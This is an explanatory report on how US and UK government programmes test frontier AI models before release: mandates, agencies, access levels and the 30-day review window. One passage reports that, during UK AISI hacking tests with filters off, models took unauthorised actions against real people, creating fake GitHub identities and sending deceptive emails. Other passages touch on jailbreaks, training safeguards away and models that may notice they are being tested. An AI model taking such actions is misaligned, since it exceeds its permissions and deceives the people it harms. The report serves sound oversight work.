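# Government Red-Teaming and Safety Testing of Frontier AI: How the Programmes Are Designed

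## What government testing of frontier AI is and how it began

In government testing of frontier AI, state agencies examine the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections against misuse. Much of this testing takes place before a developer releases a model to the public. Britain and the United States announced the first two specialised institutes in November 2023. An international network of these institutes started in 2024 with ten members, and Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since then, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis article *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The first institutes had no regulatory powers and depended on the cooperation of the companies whose models they tested.

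### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. This definition follows the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in England in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the full passage. A model can drop out of the category as more capable models appear. Newer definitions also cover more than models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help), groups of agents, and robots that run on frontier models.

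A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its outputs. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access. This difference matters to testers because a company can patch or withdraw a closed model after a bad result, but nobody can recall open weights once thousands of people have copied them.

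Every programme uses two kinds of test, and neither result means much without the other. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls it the dominant method for analysing the risks of general-purpose AI. Testers often run it with the model's safeguards reduced or removed, because they can't learn what a model knows from a refusal. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the protections stop misuse. If a model knows virology well, the capability evaluation shows how much it could help someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the safeguard evaluation shows whether a determined user could get that help from the version on sale.

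Testers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had, such as a search engine. Pre-deployment testing is testing before a model's public release.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or cause harm. Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), gives the US government's best-known definition: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Used loosely, the term covers almost any safety test, but Britain's AI Security Institute uses it more strictly. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes expert red-teaming as specialists spending time with a model, either working through a set scenario or pursuing a broad goal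 such as "make a lot of money" to see how far the model gets them. This goes deeper than an automated question set, but it costs more and covers less, and the institute usually tests each scenario only once.

### Why governments repeat what developers do

Developers already test their own models, some of them at length, so a second round at public expense needs a justification. The UK government gave its justification in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and its most distinctive argument is that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would help an attacker, a tester has to know which steps attackers find hard and which answers are correct, and states classify much of that knowledge. Companies already ran tests on biological weapons and hacking, and Executive Order 14110 required them to report the results, so the paper's claim that only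 governments can run evaluations on national security issues is too strong. But companies lack the classified intelligence about particular threat actors and the detailed paths to harm that those actors might follow.

The more familiar reason for government testing is independence. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that developers would not be "marking their own homework". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates evaluation by the developer itself and by contractors from evaluation by third parties, who have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. A state agency belongs with the third parties and can reach its own conclusions, but it still relies on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Araujo and colleagues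 think official status has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses may face tougher rules later.

Outside testing can change a product. CEPA reports that the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the model's release in 2025. The article argues in the institute's favour, and one can infer little from the number found about how many remained. But the case does show that a second team found problems OpenAI's own testing had missed.

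The last reason for governments to test models is to compare them. In 2023 the UK government complained that developers' safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency, and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Two firms can both report a low biological risk after asking different questions, grading the answers differently and making unequal efforts to draw out the model's best performance. A public tester can set every model the same tasks and repeat them as new models appear. The AI Security Institute builds its baselines by periodically running its test suites on publicly available systems. It concedes that time limits how much effort it can spend on each model, which weakens the comparisons.

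This testing is not certification. The founding paper for Britain's institute said the institute would not designate any system as "safe", and the institute has since said the science is too young for that.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, applied the idea to computing in the 1980s. Its red teams imitated attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems so that the owners could repair them. In the 1990s, companies and agencies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same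 job.

Red-teaming also has a second origin, which has less to do with breaking in. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army taught officers at Fort Leavenworth to question the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. The CIA created a unit called Red Cell. These red teams tested reasoning, often that of their own side.

AI red-teaming drew mostly on the first of these traditions. Few people in the field knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, yet within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice narrowed when it moved into AI. Most AI red teams receive a system that is already built and look for prompts that make it misbehave. Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data,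 development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. They also want red teams to examine the users, the surrounding software and the organisation that runs the system, and they warn that an exercise is only for show if there is no process for fixing what it finds.

Government programmes fit this description fairly well, since state testers often examine a model when it is nearly finished and close to launch. Some of the criticism doesn't apply to them, because an agency doesn't need to revisit the developer's reasons for building a model to find out how much it would help a hacker. The complaint about systems is harder to dismiss, because a model with web access, software tools and other agents to work with can do things that the model alone cannot. The AI Security Institute partly addresses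 this by testing models inside "scaffolding", software that supplies tools and feeds results back to the model. It has also proposed testing at intervals over a model's whole life, for instance after the developer connects a new tool.

### From Bletchley to Executive Order 14409

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the same month it hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The US AI Safety Institute followed that month as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Department of Commerce.

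On October 30, 2023, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large models trained on broad data that performed well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating hacking, or evading human control by deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards.

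These companies had to tell the government about three things:

- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of their red-team tests, with the steps they had taken in response.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies' reports had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order set a provisional reporting threshold, which the Secretary of Commerce could revise, of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, but a company knows how much it has used before testing begins.

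The reporting rules covered the companies' own test results but did not require anyone to hand a model to a government tester. The US institute got access through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST also lists a joint pre-deployment test that the American and British institutes carried out in this period.

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, but the institute continued under new names. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026, amid the president's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in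 *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about its work still call it CAISI. The second renaming barely changed its duties, since the list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

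Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on February 14, 2025. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift in the United States from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattack. Britain's 2023 list of risks had four parts: dual-use abilities such as hacking and weapons science, societal harms such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Executive Order 14110 included discriminatory outputs among the flaws a red team might look for. CAISI's 2025 mandate refers to "demonstrable risks" and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It adds foreign models, hidden backdoors and the state of international competition, but omits bias and does not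 list loss of control separately. Weapons and hacking appear on both the earlier lists and the later one, so the core of the testing did not change.

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. Within a week UK AISI, the only non-American body with access to assess the model's safety, published a warning about its hacking ability. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may volunteer it for a 30-day government review before it goes to "trusted partners", organisations such as infrastructure companies that receive it ahead of the public. The order concentrates on cyber risk and uses measured ability as its trigger, whereas the 2023 order used computing power. The Congressional Research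 Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

### The six steps of a testing programme

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI testing to car safety testing. The US highway safety agency crashes vehicles into walls with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and prescribes national standards. An AI testing programme has to go through a similar sequence, which has six steps.

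1. Mandate. Someone with authority names the testing body and the risks it covers. A mandate can pull in more than one direction: CAISI has to evaluate American models and also to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

2. Access. The tester needs the model in a form that permits serious work. UK AISI asks for a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's own technical staff.

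3. Choice of tests. The tester starts from a path to harm, identifies the ability that would remove an attacker's obstacle, and picks tasks that measure it. Some tasks are too dangerous to run, so the tester substitutes a safer proxy and then has to show that the proxy tracks the real thing. Ideally it also fixes in advance which score would count as alarming.

4. Testing. The team tries to draw out the model's best performance and compares it with that of people or of other models. Time is usually short before a launch. UK AISI therefore designs and reviews its experiments, and even drafts the form of the report, before the model arrives.

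5. Report. The findings go to the developer, to other parts of government and sometimes to the public. The more useful a finding would be to an attacker, the fewer people can see it, and UK AISI was still working out how to tell developers about results that touch on national security.

6. Decision. The developer fixes, delays or releases the model, and the government may warn, restrict or do nothing. UK AISI has no responsibility for release decisions, and Executive Order 14409 stops short of licensing. Yet voluntary testing has not kept the US government out of this step: in 2026 it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

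## Which US agencies do what

The US government has divided this testing among its agencies twice. In October 2024, President Biden assigned each major risk to a department and separated the classified tests from the unclassified ones. In June 2026, President Trump repealed that division and set up a narrower process that covers only hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are subject to it. CAISI still tests models for biological and chemical risks, but neither of the June 2026 directives assigns it that task.

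### The memorandum of October 2024

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) divided AI testing among agencies by the type of harm and by whether testers would need classified information. Executive Order 14110 had required the memorandum.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CAISI | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
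| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI | No agency yet; three agencies to write a roadmap |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy |
| Models acting autonomously | CAISI | Not assigned |

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, was to be the developers' main contact in government. It had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would measure whether a model could help with offensive hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate building other models with these abilities. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, CAISI would tell the developer.

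The NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks, but its instructions were much more detailed. It was to work mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, its agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. The testers would use restricted data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. They needed automated evaluations, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to move a company's model into a secure facility quickly. They had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. They would test it more or less as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance.

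For biological and chemical weapons, the memorandum gave the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and CAISI 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified tests, but it did not order any such tests. DHS would advise on whether a proposed test was feasible and what its results meant, and the Department of Energy would start a pilot project to provide laboratories and staff.

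One reason for the caution is that people might mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. The roadmap had to cover how to prevent this. The United States has renounced biological weapons by treaty, and a secret government laboratory that checked whether a model's instructions for making one worked could look like a breach, even if its purpose was defensive.

The memorandum also required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI to give CAISI the results within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. CAISI would report to the president at least once a year on the findings, whether developers' fixes had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough. A single civilian office would therefore have seen results on all the risks, including those it did not test itself.

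### What NSPM-11 repealed

On June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The 2024 allocation of agency roles is no longer in force as a presidential instruction.

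The repeal ended the assignments and deadlines but did not remove any agency's power to test. NSPM-11 leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact, so the NSA and the Department of Energy can choose to continue testing. They no longer have to send CAISI their results, and the yearly reports to the president are no longer required either.

NSPM-11 also provides for testing, but mostly to establish whether soldiers and intelligence officers can rely on the AI systems they use. The 2024 tests measured how much a model would help an attacker, so NSPM-11's provisions do not replace them. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War (the Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025), acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. It also calls for a test range for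 national security uses. It mentions joint red-team exercises with willing companies as one way to help those companies protect their technology, for instance against rivals who train their own models on another model's outputs.

NSPM-11 does not assign anyone to test models for biological, chemical or nuclear dangers, and it gives the Department of Commerce no task. However, it requires a classified annex within 90 days, which may contain further assignments.

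CAISI lost less than the other agencies because it had a second mandate. When the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the centre in June 2025, it told CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations and to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies on developing and running them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended building and maintaining evaluations related to national security. A slide presentation dated March 27 lists this among the items CAISI is carrying out (NIST, 2026). This second mandate is weaker than NSM-25 because a commerce secretary can instruct CAISI but cannot order the NSA to share a result with it.

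### The TRAINS Taskforce

Cooperation between CAISI and the other agencies now runs mainly through a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on November 20, 2024, four weeks after NSM-25, as a way of putting the memorandum into practice. CAISI chairs it. The other founding members were:

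- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the office that leads the military's adoption of AI;
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories;
- DHS, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The taskforce has a wider remit than any other body in the American system. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. Members lend experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and are supposed to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. According to the March 2026 presentation, the taskforce should also pass its findings to the parts of government that can use them in their own missions.

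Membership has grown since then. The March presentation still listed only the founding departments and agencies, but a May update to NIST's original announcement put the number at more than ten agencies, without naming the new members.

Little public information exists about the taskforce's work. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow tests in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST does not say how many involved other agencies, or whether the joint red-teaming exercises have taken place, so the total is much weaker evidence of the taskforce's activity than of CAISI's.

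TRAINS outlived the memorandum that prompted it, which suggests that its members find it useful. CAISI leads the group but has no power over its member departments, most of which are far larger. It can ask the NSA or a national laboratory for help, but it cannot make them put that request ahead of more urgent work.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the administration was arguing about whether to give the intelligence agencies a larger role in assessing new models. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) takes its title from a phrase the *Washington Post*'s sources used for the conflict between the Commerce Department and national security aides. The National Cyber Director, who heads the White House office for cybersecurity policy, proposed a new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. CAISI took down its web page announcing new testing agreements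 with Google, Microsoft and xAI because of "sensitivity" at the White House.

The White House order that came out of this argument, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the design work jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (Section 3) and creates no new centre. They had 60 days to produce the classified hacking benchmark, with its threshold for covered frontier models, and the voluntary framework, under which developers can also ask whether a model is covered and help choose the trusted partners.

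While designing all this, the three agencies had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of NIST. The NSA director decides what counts as a covered model and must consult the cyber director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST may therefore comment on the design but has no stated part in that decision, even though it houses CAISI, which has done more than 40 evaluations.

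The Treasury has a surprisingly large role. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, says in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the department had little to do with AI policy before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks, and he became one of the most active officials on the subject. The order also puts his department in charge of a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury office would run it or how much capacity that office had. CISA has the contacts with the companies that run power, water and hospitals, but it had lost about a third of its staff in the year before the order.

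The division of labour between the three agencies is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark and does not mention the Treasury there, although the order names all three for both tasks. The service also considers it unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building a benchmark, and with what resources. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) points out that the agencies themselves choose which hacking abilities count and where to set the threshold.

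The finished framework might settle some of this, but the White House has kept it secret. In early August an official said the tests were final but did not immediately explain what they measured or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

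By then the arrangement also included the president's new "super intelligence" task force. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its assignment as reconciling a deeply divided Cabinet. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's staff now report to the White House, so the working arrangement may differ from the one on paper.

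### The agencies by function

The table shows the formal allocation of functions. "Blank" means the order, NSPM-11 and the published descriptions of CAISI and TRAINS name no agency for the function.

| Function | Hacking | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the threshold | NSA director; the threshold is classified | Blank | Blank |
| Runs the test | Classified benchmark: blank (the order names only its designers). Unclassified tests: CAISI | Unclassified tests: CAISI. Classified tests: blank | Blank since June 2026 |
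| Holds the expertise | NSA, CISA, CAISI | National Institutes of Health, DHS, Energy Department laboratories, CAISI | Energy Department and its weapons laboratories |
| Receives the result | Benchmark: developers and researchers "as appropriate"; agencies blank. CAISI tests: developers and national security agencies | Developers and national security agencies | Blank |
| Decides | NSA director on whether a model is covered; developer on release | Developer on release; government role blank | Developer on release; government role blank |

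The developer's control over release has limits that the table does not show. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its model. Neither June directive mentions this power.

Only the expertise row has no blanks. The government has people who understand each of these weapons, and for hacking it has also named someone to set a threshold and apply it. For the other risks, no public document specifies what result would require action or which official would have to take it.

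### Who owns biological testing

On paper, CAISI's 2025 mandate makes it responsible for unclassified tests of biological and chemical risks. The NIST presentation of March 2026 still lists biology and chemistry among the areas CAISI assesses. CAISI's partners include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Chemical testing has continued since the order. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

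No agency has been publicly named as responsible for classified biological testing. The 2024 memorandum ordered only a roadmap and a pilot project before NSPM-11 repealed it. Unclassified tests cannot draw on secret intelligence about particular attackers, and the ability to use that intelligence was one of the main reasons for governments to test models.

The order covers only hacking, and the officials it names specialise in finance, signals intelligence and network defence. The gap is arguably small in practice, because the leading models are general-purpose systems. A company whose new model is much better at biology has probably made it better at programming too, so the model may well cross the hacking threshold and reach government reviewers anyway, though the order would send it to them as a cyber risk.

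The argument also fails for models trained mainly on biological data, which might help someone design a pathogen but be of no use to a hacker. Executive Order 14110 covered these models with a separate and much lower computing threshold, but Executive Order 14409 has no way to cover them.

If the government assigns classified biological tests to an agency, it will most likely choose the Department of Energy. Horizon points to the department's weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which have secure facilities and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In mid-2025, during an earlier period of doubt about CAISI's future, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as places that could take on such evaluations.

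Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects AI in biology to have a "Mythos moment" soon, though many others are sceptical. Horizon thinks such an event would bring in a different set of agencies, just as Mythos brought in the Treasury. The government would then choose its biological testers during an emergency, and a classified testing programme takes months to build. NSM-25 allowed seven months for the roadmap alone.

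### One office sets the standard and applies it

Responsibility is allocated most clearly for hacking, but critics object that too much of it rests with one office. In the order, the sentence that gives the NSA director the decision directly follows a clause about the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads this as authority both to set the standard and to make the final determination on each model. On that reading, nobody outside the office checks its work, and nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

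Suppose the benchmark is good at measuring whether a model can find software flaws but poor at measuring whether it can move through a company's network once inside. A model with the second skill would score below the threshold, and the NSA, applying its test correctly, would conclude that the model was not covered. The error would be discovered only after someone had used the model in an attack.

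The objection also applies to CAISI, which writes and runs its own tests. But CAISI's evaluations do not by themselves give a model an official status, and the centre has published some of its methods for others to criticise, whereas the NSA's benchmark is classified from the start. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay secret, but argues that the government could still publish three things: the kinds of ability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence, and the steps by which the NSA director reaches a decision. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from these.

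The Federation of American Scientists goes further and wants a separate assessor. It suggests using federally funded research and development centres, which are private non-profit or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. It names units of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres to do the assessments, and government officials would make the final decision. Federal agencies already approve cloud computing services in a similar way.

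The federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The order sets no criteria, although a company that becomes a trusted partner gets a powerful model before its competitors do.

The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. The argument is convincing on money, but time is the harder problem. The government has at most 30 days with a covered model before the model goes to trusted partners, so an assessor who needs ten days would use a third of that period.

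The centres are also only partly independent. They don't need the developers' money, but they do need money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch a technical mistake in the benchmark, but less so to tell their sponsor that it had set the wrong threshold.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA is still a reasonable choice to test models for hacking ability. Horizon says it has one of the government's strongest groups of technical experts in the field, and its director is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks. NSA staff know how capable attackers work, partly because they do similar work themselves. A benchmark has to distinguish models that can only repeat known techniques from those that can attack a well-defended target in new ways, which few people outside intelligence agencies have practised. Secrecy also helps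 keep the test questions out of the training data for developers' next models.

The choice also has a precedent in Biden's 2024 memorandum, which gave classified cyber testing to the NSA, even though the two administrations agreed on little else in AI policy. The NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations, which suggests that technical staff are cooperating despite the rivalry in Washington.

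The main objection to the NSA as an evaluator is that it has other interests. It collects foreign intelligence, and its director also commands the military's operations in cyberspace. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is therefore useful to the same official who has to judge how dangerous it is. Developers might reasonably worry about what else the agency would do with early access, and under a voluntary framework they can decline to take part. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models, and OpenAI has publicly urged the government to keep CAISI involved and give it a more central role.

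Uren takes a middle position. He argues that the government should draw on the intelligence agencies wherever they have expertise, but that they shouldn't have sole responsibility for model assessment, because the NSA does not specialise in biological and chemical weapons and AI affects much more than security. The 2024 design came close to this. It left the classified hacking tests with the NSA and required the agency to send its results to a civilian office within 30 days. Restoring that requirement would let CAISI notice when the NSA's results differed from its own, without creating a new institution or changing who runs the benchmark.

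## How governments get access to unreleased models

An agency can't test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access. In the United States the developer may refuse, whereas the European Union can demand access by law. Some American developers can provide access under standing agreements with CAISI, which cover national security risks in general. Since August 2026, American developers have also been able to submit models under the voluntary framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. The White House keeps that framework secret, and the order doesn't mention CAISI's agreements or explain how the framework relates to them.

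### The agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a record of the parties' intentions that usually can't be enforced in court. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda let the centre receive each company's major new models before and after public release. They also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

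The Trump administration kept these agreements but renegotiated them to match the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson calling the two partnerships "ongoing". On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which also cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and research.

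The purpose has shifted since 2024, from safety across a range of risks in the first announcement to national security in the one from May 2026. The later announcement also adds tests in classified settings and informing the government about the state of international competition in AI. Some of the work is still ordinary research on methods. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's plans to work with NIST on better ways to probe a system for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse.

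CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, counting all finished tests whether or not it published the results. Some of those tests covered unreleased models, so developers have evidently been supplying them. It is less clear what developers have promised, because NIST's announcement doesn't specify how early a company must supply a model, how long the testers may keep it, or what happens if the company withholds one.

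### What the developer hands over

"Access" can mean anything from a customer account to a full copy of the model. The table compares five levels.

| Level of access | Tests it permits | What testers still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Question sets, multi-step tasks, attacks on the safeguards like those a customer could try | Whether a refusal hides real knowledge |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | Direct measurement of dangerous abilities | How much of that help the public version would give |
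| Reasoning visible | Checks on how the model reached an answer, and whether it suspected a test | Whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Attempts to bring out abilities that normal prompting misses, or to train the safeguards away | What happens inside the model |
| Weights | All tests of the model itself, including study of its internal activity and tests on a government's own computers | How well the developer's outside protections work, such as account bans and monitoring |

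Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The model refuses to answer through the ordinary interface, and answers badly when the safeguards are off. The tester then reads the model's reasoning and may find that it misunderstood the format of the question, which is a fault in the test. If it didn't, a short round of fine-tuning on related problems might show whether the model already had the knowledge.

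A thorough programme asks for at least two versions of the same model. Testers need the product as the public will get it to evaluate safeguards, and a more open version to evaluate capabilities. More access isn't better for every purpose, because a team that holds only the weights can't tell whether the developer's filters, which are separate software, would have caught a malicious customer.

CAISI often gets the second level of access. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes don't. The May announcement doesn't mention visible reasoning, fine-tuning or weights, but the Energy Department's 2024 instructions, since repealed, covered both fine-tuning and moving the model itself.

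*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This seems right, but developers have a good reason to resist handing over the weights. The weights are the most valuable thing an AI company owns, and each additional copy is another that somebody could steal. Letting testers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers is a reasonable compromise, since they can change its behaviour without holding a copy.

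### Where the test runs and who may see the model

The easiest arrangement is for testers to send their questions to the developer's servers. This doesn't work for classified tests, because the questions contain secrets and ordinary commercial servers aren't approved to receive them. Either the model has to move into a government facility or the developer has to run it on a separate system approved for classified material. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models covered by the May agreements "will be tested" in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, so they allow it without requiring it.

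The location also matters for safety, because a tester who asks for a model without safeguards has to supply some of its own. In July 2026 UK AISI gave two models internet access for hacking tests and switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours, not to 19 separate incidents, and began building network controls and real-time monitoring.

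Executive Order 14409 makes access to covered frontier models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will copy or misuse the model.

The framework apparently turns these headings into rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of them, citing people who attended or heard about the August 4 White House briefings. The model would be kept in a high-security environment, detailed logs would record who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company would have to restrict its use of its newest model for up to a month, and its engineers might find it harder to fix flaws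 during the review. The reported wording could also refer to government employees, which would make the rule an ordinary precaution against leaks.

### The 30-day window

The order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The public release comes later still. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave the government the model for three days would still be within the order's terms.

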